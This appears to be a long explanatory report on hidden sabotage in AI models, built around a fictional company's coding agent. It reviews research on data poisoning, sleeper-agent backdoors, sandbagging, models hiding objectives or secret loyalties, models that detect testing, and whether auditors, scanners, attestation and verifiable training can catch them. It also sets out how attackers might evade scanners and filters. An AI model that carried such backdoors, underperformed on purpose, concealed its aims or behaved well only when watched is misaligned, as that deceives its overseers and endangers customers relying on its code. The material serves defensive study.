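The researchers had full control of training, and the models are now several generations old. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a more specialised kind of adversarial training has since removed backdoors more successfully in the models researchers tried it on, without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training still does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

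*Sleeper Agents* left open how much bad data an attacker would need. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute answered part of that question. They found that about 250 poisoned documents worked for every size of model they tried, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They had expected the attacker to need a fixed share of the training data. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. A hundred documents did not work reliably.

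The researchers deliberately planted a crude behaviour. When the trigger appeared, the models produced gibberish, which is useless to a spy and easy to spot. The researchers did not know whether so few documents could also teach subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, came closer to the fictional company's situation by poisoning agents that use tools and browse the web. A small number of bad examples was enough to make the agents leak a user's confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared, while still doing well on their normal tasks. In one version of the attack, the researchers got bad examples into the training data without touching it themselves, by planting instructions in pages and tools that another model used while it collected examples. Four guardrail models, meant to block harmful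 behaviour, and one method that inspects the weights all failed to stop the attack. The agents were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for when they judged each defence.

### How auditors have done with more and less access

An auditor normally has to search without that knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind trial of such a search. They trained a model to give the answers it had learned its scoring system would favour, even when those preferences were silly, and to hide this aim when questioned. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

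This is the best evidence that access matters, but it comes from four teams and one model. The teams also knew there was something to find. The training data contained documents describing the scoring system's quirks, a large clue for anyone who could search it, and a competent saboteur wouldn't leave such an explanation in the data.

Auditors did much worse when some of the models contained no sabotage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly unless the request contained a password, and three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as often using double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours and white-box access,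 but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three of the other models as sandbaggers.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two out of five right, slightly below the two and a half that guessing by coin toss would have averaged. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some honest models, though, so an improvement after training did not prove sandbagging. Examples from a different task did not work, which is a problem for a provider that doesn't know which task a saboteur has chosen.

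The fictional company's position is much more like the second contest, because it has no reason to think its agent is sabotaged and a false accusation would do it serious harm.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a program so that they could repeat the contest hundreds of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, Meta's openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered everybody, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

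The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied snippets of text for the tested model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed things that the tested model would not reveal in conversation. The hardest versions had learned from examples instead of written descriptions and had the strictest training against confessing. On these, the investigator's success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

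Tools that read the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools, which seems to contradict the 2025 trial. But the investigating program did not have the training data, and it often failed to follow up useful clues from the internals. A human specialist might have done better with them. All 56 versions had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the program would wrongly flag a clean model. The researchers also suspect that hidden behaviours added in one narrow training step may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually.

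### Scanners that search for the trigger

Microsoft has instead tried to extract the trigger from the suspect model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. Their scanner has the model generate text from almost no prompt, hundreds of times, and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then feeds each fragment back and checks whether the model behaves as it would with a trigger, attending to the fragment almost separately from the rest of the request and giving unusually predictable answers.

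The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model the researchers examined, a single piece did so about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the rule of three, 13 clean results are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 20%, which would be a problem for anyone scanning thousands of models.

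Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that customers can reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is less able to reconstruct triggers for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code, which is the fictional company's concern. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

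Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised data. Their alternative is to take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about ten thousand ordinary requests until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. Because those requests don't contain the trigger, the copy learns everything except the backdoor. They then give both models a wide range of other requests and see where the two differ most.

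One of the backdoors Haselhorst and colleagues tested responded to gushing enthusiasm about Harry Potter. When they ranked 518 groups of requests by how much the models differed, the groups related to the backdoor came near the top. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.18. On another team's reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, whose trigger is an arbitrary marker, the method scored only 0.40. Haselhorst and colleagues had also added some groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of requests would contain a few. That is reasonable for Harry Potter, but much less so for a trigger like the name of one small software company.

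Hidden sabotage is far easier to detect when testers already know something about it. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have recognised almost without error when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, but a saboteur who knew about such a classifier might train the model to evade it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) could identify known triggers nearly perfectly from internal features in small models. Disabling those features rarely stopped the behaviour, so detecting a trigger reliably does not necessarily show what to change in the model to remove the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

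### Looking for a loyalty

A secret loyalty gives these scanners less to find, because a loyal model may have no fixed response for them to notice.

In the newest test, Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician, then questioned them in five ways while varying how much the auditor knew. Auditors never caught a loyal model when they knew only that it might be loyal to someone, or when they also knew which kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. Each combination of model and method got only 30 answers, so by the rule of three, the true success rate for each could be as high as 10%. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded 17% of the time. An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models couldn't reliably tell the loyal ones from unmodified ones until it knew nearly everything.

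In principle, an auditor could test every suspected beneficiary. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pairing, would take 200,000 conversations, and the auditor would still miss the sabotage if the real beneficiary were not among the 100.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These results are encouraging because finding a single poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

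But 3% is far more than the 0.00016% in the 250-document experiment. At that lower rate, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no poisoned documents, so the provider would have to check everything. If its filter wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, a collection of a billion with 250 poisoned documents would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Lamerton and Roger also point to recent experiments in which bad behaviour spread through training examples that looked innocent, so a filter that looks for suspicious content might find nothing to flag.

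### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Test results are less informative if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well leading models could tell test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test in about 13% of its automated audit conversations. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

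Researchers mostly worry that a model might develop hidden goals of its own, learn to tell tests from real work, and behave well only when tested. A saboteur could more simply train a model to misbehave when it sees signs of real work. *Sleeper Agents* used the year as a stand-in for such signs, since a model that misbehaves only from next year on will pass every test this year. The rule of three then fails completely, because all the tests come from the requests on which the model behaves well.

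Providers can make tests more lifelike by replaying real requests, if their customers allow it, or by suppressing the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did. Either method would help find sabotage whose trigger distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but neither would help much if the trigger is one company's name.

### Who tests from outside, and what they may see

The UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of America's NIST, are the two best-known government testers. Both usually test commercial models under voluntary agreements, so a provider can decide what the testers see.

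Both agencies worked with OpenAI in 2025. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and the company fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested the safeguards against biological weapons with unusually deep access, including versions of the model with some protections switched off. Both were looking for weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. Neither reported checking whether somebody inside OpenAI had altered the model, though the British institute's part in the poisoning and sandbagging experiments shows that it has people who would know how to check.

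Rival companies can also test one another. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's leading public models and published the results at the same time. Anthropic mainly looked for tendencies towards harmful action, and said OpenAI's findings taught it about limitations in its own models. A competitor has a good commercial reason to report what it finds. But a company is unlikely to give a competitor its weights or training data, so these tests have the same black-box limits as a customer's.

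The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could have steadier access than METR has had, because they would work inside the companies for longer. But Amodei promised them as part of a call to slow AI development, and an evaluator who measures how fast research is going may never check who edited a training file. It would help a customer worried about sabotage if the evaluators had access to the weights, the training data and the records of who changed them, and could publish findings even if the provider objected.

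### Bug bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report, and it can buy many hours of testing. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past new filters designed to block help with chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the attempt. Four got through every stage, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

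The participants knew exactly what counted as success, which testers looking for a hidden trigger would not. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a filter of this type. The backdoor otherwise weakened the filter so little that red-teaming could miss it. Thousands of people could therefore attack a sabotaged filter, fail to get through, and leave the provider more confident in it than before.

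A provider could find out how good its testers are by planting a harmless backdoor in a private copy of the model and paying whoever finds it. If nine out of ten teams missed it, a report that found no backdoor in the real model would be very weak evidence that there isn't one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise similar exercises, in which private security firms try to poison leading models.

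Researchers who test a model without an invitation risk having the provider close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms, and OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering is broad enough to worry them. In March 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have since made a version of that promise to independent evaluators who meet certain conditions.

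American law offers patchier protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but private parties can still sue. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let researchers get around technical locks to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. Better protection would bring more people to the search, but they would still have only black-box access, with which auditors have been least successful at finding hidden aims and loyalties.

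### Do defenders have the advantage?

When Anthropic announced the 250-document result, it argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender examines the data or the finished model, and can't revise them afterwards, while the defender can keep looking for years with better tools. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, is similarly hopeful and urges researchers to make the problem a priority.

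In an experiment that directly supports the argument, Haselhorst and colleagues acted as an attacker who knew how their detection method worked and trained the model to evade it. They could not suppress the warning signs without weakening the backdoor. However, they tried only one kind of evasion and had designed the method themselves, so a determined opponent might do better.

Critics of the argument can reply that an attacker can practise first, by downloading an open model, poisoning it and running the published scanners on it until one version gets through, and only then attacking the real target. In *Malice in Agentland*, filters and guardrails failed even against attacks that nobody had tailored to them. Banerjee and Aarne divide the defences into securing the developer's systems, checking data, auditing models, and monitoring them in use, and judge all four "significantly underdeveloped".

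Both sides have a point, and which one is right depends largely on who the defender is. A provider has the data, the weights and the records of who changed what, which helped most in the experiments. It has a real advantage over outside attackers, but a smaller one over its own staff and executives. The fictional company has no access to the data, weights or records. It can question the agent as much as its contract allows, but the experiments give it little reason to expect that this would reveal sabotage.

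The provider also has this advantage only as long as it keeps the training data and every released version of the weights. If it deletes them when it retires the model that wrote the password-reset page, it won't be able to check that model with better scanners developed later.

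## Can a customer check which model answers, and how it was made?

Clean test results help the fictional company only if the testers examined the same model that answers its developers. The company would also like to know whether the provider trained that model with the data and methods it describes. Customers already have ways to check which model answers, though most of these ways require a copy of the weights. Checks on training exist only as research prototypes.

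### Comparing answers in bulk

A customer can't tell whether the same model is answering by sending a question twice and comparing the answers, because one model often answers in different ways. At each step a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the serving software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. Answers vary even at temperature zero, when the software should always take the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab put one question to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the number of requests the servers were handling at once varied, which changed the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding.

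An auditor therefore compares many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a commercial service and from a reference copy of the model. They lined up pairs of answers, counted the positions at which both had the same character, and calculated

distance = agreement within the reference set + agreement within the service's set − 2 × agreement between the two sets

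If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose answers agree at 12 positions on average within each set, but at only 9 across the two sets. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and count how often the piles are at least that far apart.

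In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. It detected heavy rounding of the weights well but did poorly on lighter rounding, from 32 to 16 bits per number.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers tried the test on 31 endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model. Nine companies ran the endpoints and said that each served one of four Llama models published by Meta. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Every endpoint at Perplexity failed, and one was about as far from the real model as a different company's model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1.

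All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded the company, and the researchers say they told it nothing about the work before publication. A failed test doesn't prove fraud, since rounding or a software bug can also change the answers. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change of this kind.

### When a seller switches models only some of the time

A dishonest seller can save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. An auditor then has to find the few answers from the cheaper model among many genuine ones, without accusing honest sellers who use a different temperature or add their own standing instructions.

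*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of whether a seller is serving the model it claims. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how improbable each of the seller's answers is under it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the probabilities of all the answers together, so the auditor adjusts the temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal. If the seller has substituted another model, some answers remain far too improbable after the adjustment, and the auditor counts them.

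When a seller diverted 10% of requests to a substitute model, this test used 200 requests and caught the seller at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. The requests cost under $0.16, and the test also needed a few minutes on a graphics chip. In the company's own comparison, two older tests, including its adaptation of the one by Gao and colleagues, caught none of the 10% cases. The new test did worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. In the setting closest to ordinary use, it never caught this substitution when 10% of requests were diverted, and caught it only 7% of the time when 25% were.

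Standing instructions are a particular problem for audits of agents. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that they can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag an honest provider for swapping models. It instead puts the agent in set situations and records which tools it calls. Precision also affects the result. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguished endpoints selling the same model at different declared precision perfectly in one case, but only somewhat better than chance in another. Different companies ran the endpoints, so precision may not have been the only cause.

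*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites work in which sellers also evaded detection by substituting models at random or by recognising standard test questions. That paper's rank-based test looks like ordinary traffic because it needs only one answer per prompt from the seller. But the auditor typically has to generate 100 more per prompt from a local copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

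The fictional company has no local copy of the model. If it buys through a reseller, it could use the developer's own service as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers this way, with both proprietary and open models, and tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts. If the company buys directly from the developer, it can only compare the service's answers over time, a use Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. The company could save 250 answers on the day it signs the contract and repeat the prompts every month for about a dollar.

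Testing a model against a baseline might expose a clumsy alteration made during the contract. When Gao and colleagues briefly trained a small Llama model on 1,000 extra examples of code, their test detected the change more than half the time, even with prompts unrelated to code. But a legitimate update would also trigger the test, and the result would not show what had changed. A model sabotaged before the company signed would match its own baseline, so the test would miss it.

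### What Claude's users noticed in 2025

In August 2025 users of Claude began to complain that its answers had worsened, and some suspected Anthropic of quietly serving a cheaper model when demand was high. On 17 September Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in which it denied ever reducing quality because of demand and blamed three overlapping bugs.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a longer memory. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message misrouted. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into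 English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token.

The users were right that something had changed, but they could not prove what it was or how many requests it affected. At a rate of 0.8%, a sample of 250 answers would contain about two from the wrong servers, too few for a statistical test to detect. The misrouting was uneven, because a customer whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One company could have received poor answers for a month while another with the same contract noticed nothing.

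Even with full access to its own systems, Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its routine tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The explanation is detailed and plausible, but customers had only Anthropic's word that the causes were accidental.

### Tampering after the model has run

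The second and third bugs damaged answers in the step that picks each token but left the weights intact. Somebody could also interfere with that step on purpose. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* that whoever controls it could tilt a model's wording in a chosen direction without triggering the detectors they tried. However, they counted words and did not show that any credit rating changed.

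Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker who replaced a model's standing instructions could include the trigger for a backdoor already in its weights. A customer who wants proof of what produced an answer therefore needs it to cover the instructions and the serving software as well as the weights.

### Signatures, sealed hardware and mathematical proofs

Three techniques offer stronger evidence than a statistical comparison.

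| Technique | What goes in | What it proves | Cost for a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | The weights file and the publisher's secret key | The file is the one the publisher signed | Negligible |
| Hardware attestation | Hashes of the software and weights, signed by the chip | This machine loaded this software and these weights | A modest slowdown, plus suitable chips throughout |
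| Zero-knowledge proof | The request, the answer and a published fingerprint of the weights | These weights produced this answer | Far beyond practical use |

Signing is already in use for open models. Nvidia began signing the models in its public catalogue in 2025, and anyone who downloads one can check the signature. A customer that buys access over the internet doesn't receive the model file, so it can't make this check.

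Attestation fills that gap with a signed report from the provider's hardware. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it is loading, and that software can then hash the weights. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes and that number, which shows that the report is fresh. The customer then checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hashes with published ones. If the customer encrypts its request so that only this sealed environment can read it, the customer also knows that no other machine answered.

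The customer still needs to know what the hashed software does, so the provider has to publish the code or let somebody trustworthy inspect it. The hardware must also resist attacks by its owner. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, which an outside hacker rarely has but the provider always does.

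Apple has used attestation since 2024 for the servers that handle its phones' harder AI requests, and Google announced a similar system for some consumer features in November 2025. Microsoft rents out machines with attested Nvidia chips, on which a customer can run an open model. Several small companies sell access to open models on such hardware. These services are mainly meant to keep customers' data private. At the end of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave ordinary business customers an attestation of which weights had produced their answers, although Anthropic had published research on how such a service could work.

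A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets the provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that current systems need thousands of times as much computation as running the model normally, and take up to 15 minutes to prove one token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving each token of a 2,000-token password-reset page separately would take about three weeks, and leading models are much larger. The technique is improving quickly, though. In a 2022 system that Gao and colleagues cite, one proof for an image classifier small enough for a phone took 41 minutes.

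### Why nobody can rebuild a model to check it

A customer who knows which weights answered still doesn't know how the provider made them. An outsider can't check this by repeating the training run and comparing hashes, because rounding differences give each run different weights. Even in a simple sum, changing the order of the additions can change the rounding. On a normal computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place.

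Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation somewhat. Megha Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), got identical weights from three different types of graphics chip by calculating at higher precision and recording how the first run rounded its results. Their largest language model had about 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model today.

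Even if the arithmetic could be reproduced exactly, an outsider would need the provider's private data and code to repeat the training run, and repeating it would cost about as much as the first run. An exact repeat would also miss poisoned data, because the same documents would produce the same backdoor. Reproducible software builds have the same weakness, since they rely on someone having checked the source code.

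### Four properties that models lack

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that well-run software supply chains have and AI systems lack. The first is verifiability, which means an outsider can independently confirm that a file is what its producer claims. They propose breaking the production of a model into steps. Cleaning data, rounding weights and converting files give the same result every time, so an outsider could repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training run would then need other evidence, such as attestation. They also suggest checking whether a second training run falls within the normal range of variation, but a model with a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged could easily pass that check.

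Versioning lets a customer keep every component of its system unchanged and return to an earlier state. The fictional company can't do this once the provider has updated the agent. Some providers sell dated versions, which helps, but the customer can't verify that a version has stayed the same, and the provider decides when to retire it. Cesarano and Monperrus want contracts that bind the provider to a cryptographic fingerprint of what it serves.

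The third property, observability, would let a customer detect a change in behaviour and trace it to a cause. Ordinary software often fails with an error message, whereas a model keeps producing plausible text. If the provider tightened a filter, edited the standing instructions and rounded the weights more heavily within the same fortnight, the company would see only that the code had got worse. Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling every answer with the versions of everything that produced it. Such labels would have shortened the search for the Claude bugs in 2025. They would also show which version wrote the password-reset page, if the customer could trust them.

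Traceability means that an investigator can list everything that went into a model and everything later made from it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion pictures with captions. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible, but no record listed them all. Anyone who found a poisoned document in a provider's data would also have to search for the models trained on it. The search would have to include models trained on other models' outputs, since developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one.

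Cesarano and Monperrus acknowledge that providers have commercial and legal reasons to hide this history. They suggest signed statements that reveal as little as possible, and expect regulators or customers will have to demand them.

### Checking a sample of the training run

Jin and colleagues have built AFTUNE, a system that gives a customer evidence about one part of how a model was made, its fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the provider adapts an existing model using examples the customer supplies, without handing over the weights. The provider could cheat by skipping half the training, starting from a cheaper model or putting a backdoor into the data.

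AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer, which commits the provider to those numbers. Afterwards the customer chooses some blocks, and a sealed environment on an ordinary processor repeats their calculations and reports whether the results match within a small allowance for rounding. This keeps the weights hidden from the customer, and the sealed environment doesn't have to hold the whole model.

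The provider doesn't know which blocks the customer will check. If it tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checked ten at random, the customer would detect the tampering 65% of the time. If it altered only one block, the chance would be 1%. A customer worried about poisoning can do better by checking only the blocks where data enters. In one example with a tenth of the data poisoned, checking 10% of those blocks gave a 98% chance of detection, compared with 36% for checking 20% of all blocks at random.

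With larger blocks, training took 11% longer for a model with 14 billion weights and 18% longer for one with 8 billion. Smaller blocks make tampering easier to catch, but with them training took 28% and 36% longer. The system also stored about 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples on the larger model, even with the largest blocks. At that rate, fine-tuning on a million examples would produce about 87 terabytes of records.

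The same method can check ordinary answers. Recording them slowed the two language models by 4% to 15%, and verifying part of one answer took between 6 and 27 seconds. But the provider would have to calculate at 32-bit precision, because the rounding allowance at 16 bits is wide enough to hide deliberate interference. Providers usually run models at lower precision, so the real slowdown would probably be greater than 4% to 15%.

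AFTUNE has two important limits for the fictional company. The customer can recognise altered data only because it supplied and hashed the data first, whereas a provider collects its own data for its main training runs. AFTUNE also assumes that the provider's original model is trustworthy. Jin and colleagues reason that the provider can't have sabotaged that model for a particular customer, because it publishes the model's hash before it has a contract with that customer. That reasoning is fair for a provider that wants to cheat a client on a fine-tuning job, but much weaker for a foreign state that wants flaws in a whole country's software, or an employee who already knows which companies buy the provider's models.

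### What the developer would have to do

Only the developer can protect the original model. The first of Banerjee and Aarne's four defences is to secure the developer's training systems. They want approval from several people for any change to the data, storage that nobody can overwrite, and regular checks that each dataset still matches its hash. They also suggest saving a snapshot of the weights at every training step. A snapshot of a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, so a million steps would fill a million terabytes, and they accept that nobody has a practical way to store this much data.

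Their second defence is to check the data itself, which takes extraordinary accuracy. In their example, a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in the earlier experiment would make up about 287,000 of them. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned material, an attacker could compensate by planting 287 million tokens, still less than 0.0003% of the total. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest periodically planting known bad samples to check whether the filter still works, since a saboteur might weaken the filter instead of evading it.

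The third defence is to audit the model at every saved stage and keep signed records of the results. Hidden behaviour may well escape the audits, as the experiments with planted backdoors showed. But if somebody discovered the trigger later, investigators could try it on each saved stage to find when the behaviour first appeared. That date could determine how much the fictional company recovers, because OpenAI's liability cap depends on when the event behind the claim happened.

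The last defence, AI control, assumes that the model may be compromised. The developer or customer limits what the model can do, runs it in isolation, logs its actions and inspects its reasoning. This works best against conspicuous acts, such as copying passwords to an outside address. It is less effective against a missing security check, because the monitor has to notice an omission that the company's own reviewers overlooked.

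### Perfect records of a sabotaged model

Suppose the provider recorded every dataset, signed each stage of training, published the hash of the finished weights and gave customers an attestation with every answer. The fictional company could then rule out a reseller that had swapped the model, an intruder who had replaced the weights after signing, and an employee who had altered the serving software. These are real dangers, and the company can't currently rule out any of them.

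None of these records would reveal poison that was in the public code before the provider collected it. The provider would hash the poisoned files along with the rest, and every later signature would be valid. The records would also look normal if an executive had approved the poisoned data, because they would show a properly authorised change. In both cases, the company would have signed proof of which model wrote its password-reset page, even though that model was sabotaged.

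## Can a customer protect itself by switching, splitting or excluding providers?

Even with clean tests and signed records, the fictional company would still be unsure about its coding agent, so it may prefer measures that need no help from the provider. It can switch providers, split its work among several, exclude some, or check the agent's work more carefully. Most of these measures protect a customer better against outages and commercial disputes than against sabotage.

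### What it costs to leave

Changing models is technically easy. Providers accept requests in similar formats, and tools such as LiteLLM let a customer change supplier by editing a few settings. But a customer that installs such a tool to depend less on its model provider also adds another supplier, and intruders backdoored LiteLLM early in 2026.

Most of the expense of switching comes from redoing the work the company has built around the old model, including its instructions, tests and any fine-tuned versions. If four engineers, who each cost $5,000 a week, spend six weeks on this, it costs $120,000. Running the old and new agents side by side for a month adds $50,000, so the move costs $170,000, or 28% of the annual fee.

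The contract may also make switching more expensive. Business customers often commit for a year, and the contract renews unless one side gives notice, commonly thirty days before the end. A customer that leaves early usually still owes the remaining fees unless the provider has seriously broken the contract. Customers who pay as they go can leave more easily. Under Anthropic's standard terms, they can end the agreement at any time, while Anthropic must normally give thirty days' notice. But Anthropic can suspend access immediately if it believes the law forbids the service, its systems are under attack or the customer has broken its rules.

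Leaving also doesn't fix work the agent has already done. If the company left on the day it discovered the gap in its password-reset page, all the other code the agent had written would still be in the product. Checking that code for sabotage could easily cost more than the move. The company would also know no more about how the new provider trained its model than it knew about how the old provider trained its own.

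### When the provider cuts off access

Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it within days of its launch. Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of the more powerful Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against hacking. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

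The suspension also cut off customers who had bought access through partner cloud platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had promised to deter security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. Customers went almost three weeks without Fable 5, but Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many could probably have used an older Claude instead. A second provider would also have helped, though less than one might expect, because OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in the same month at the government's request.

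Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before.

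Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of his users' traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the tool. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX uses the models. Neither company published the financial terms.

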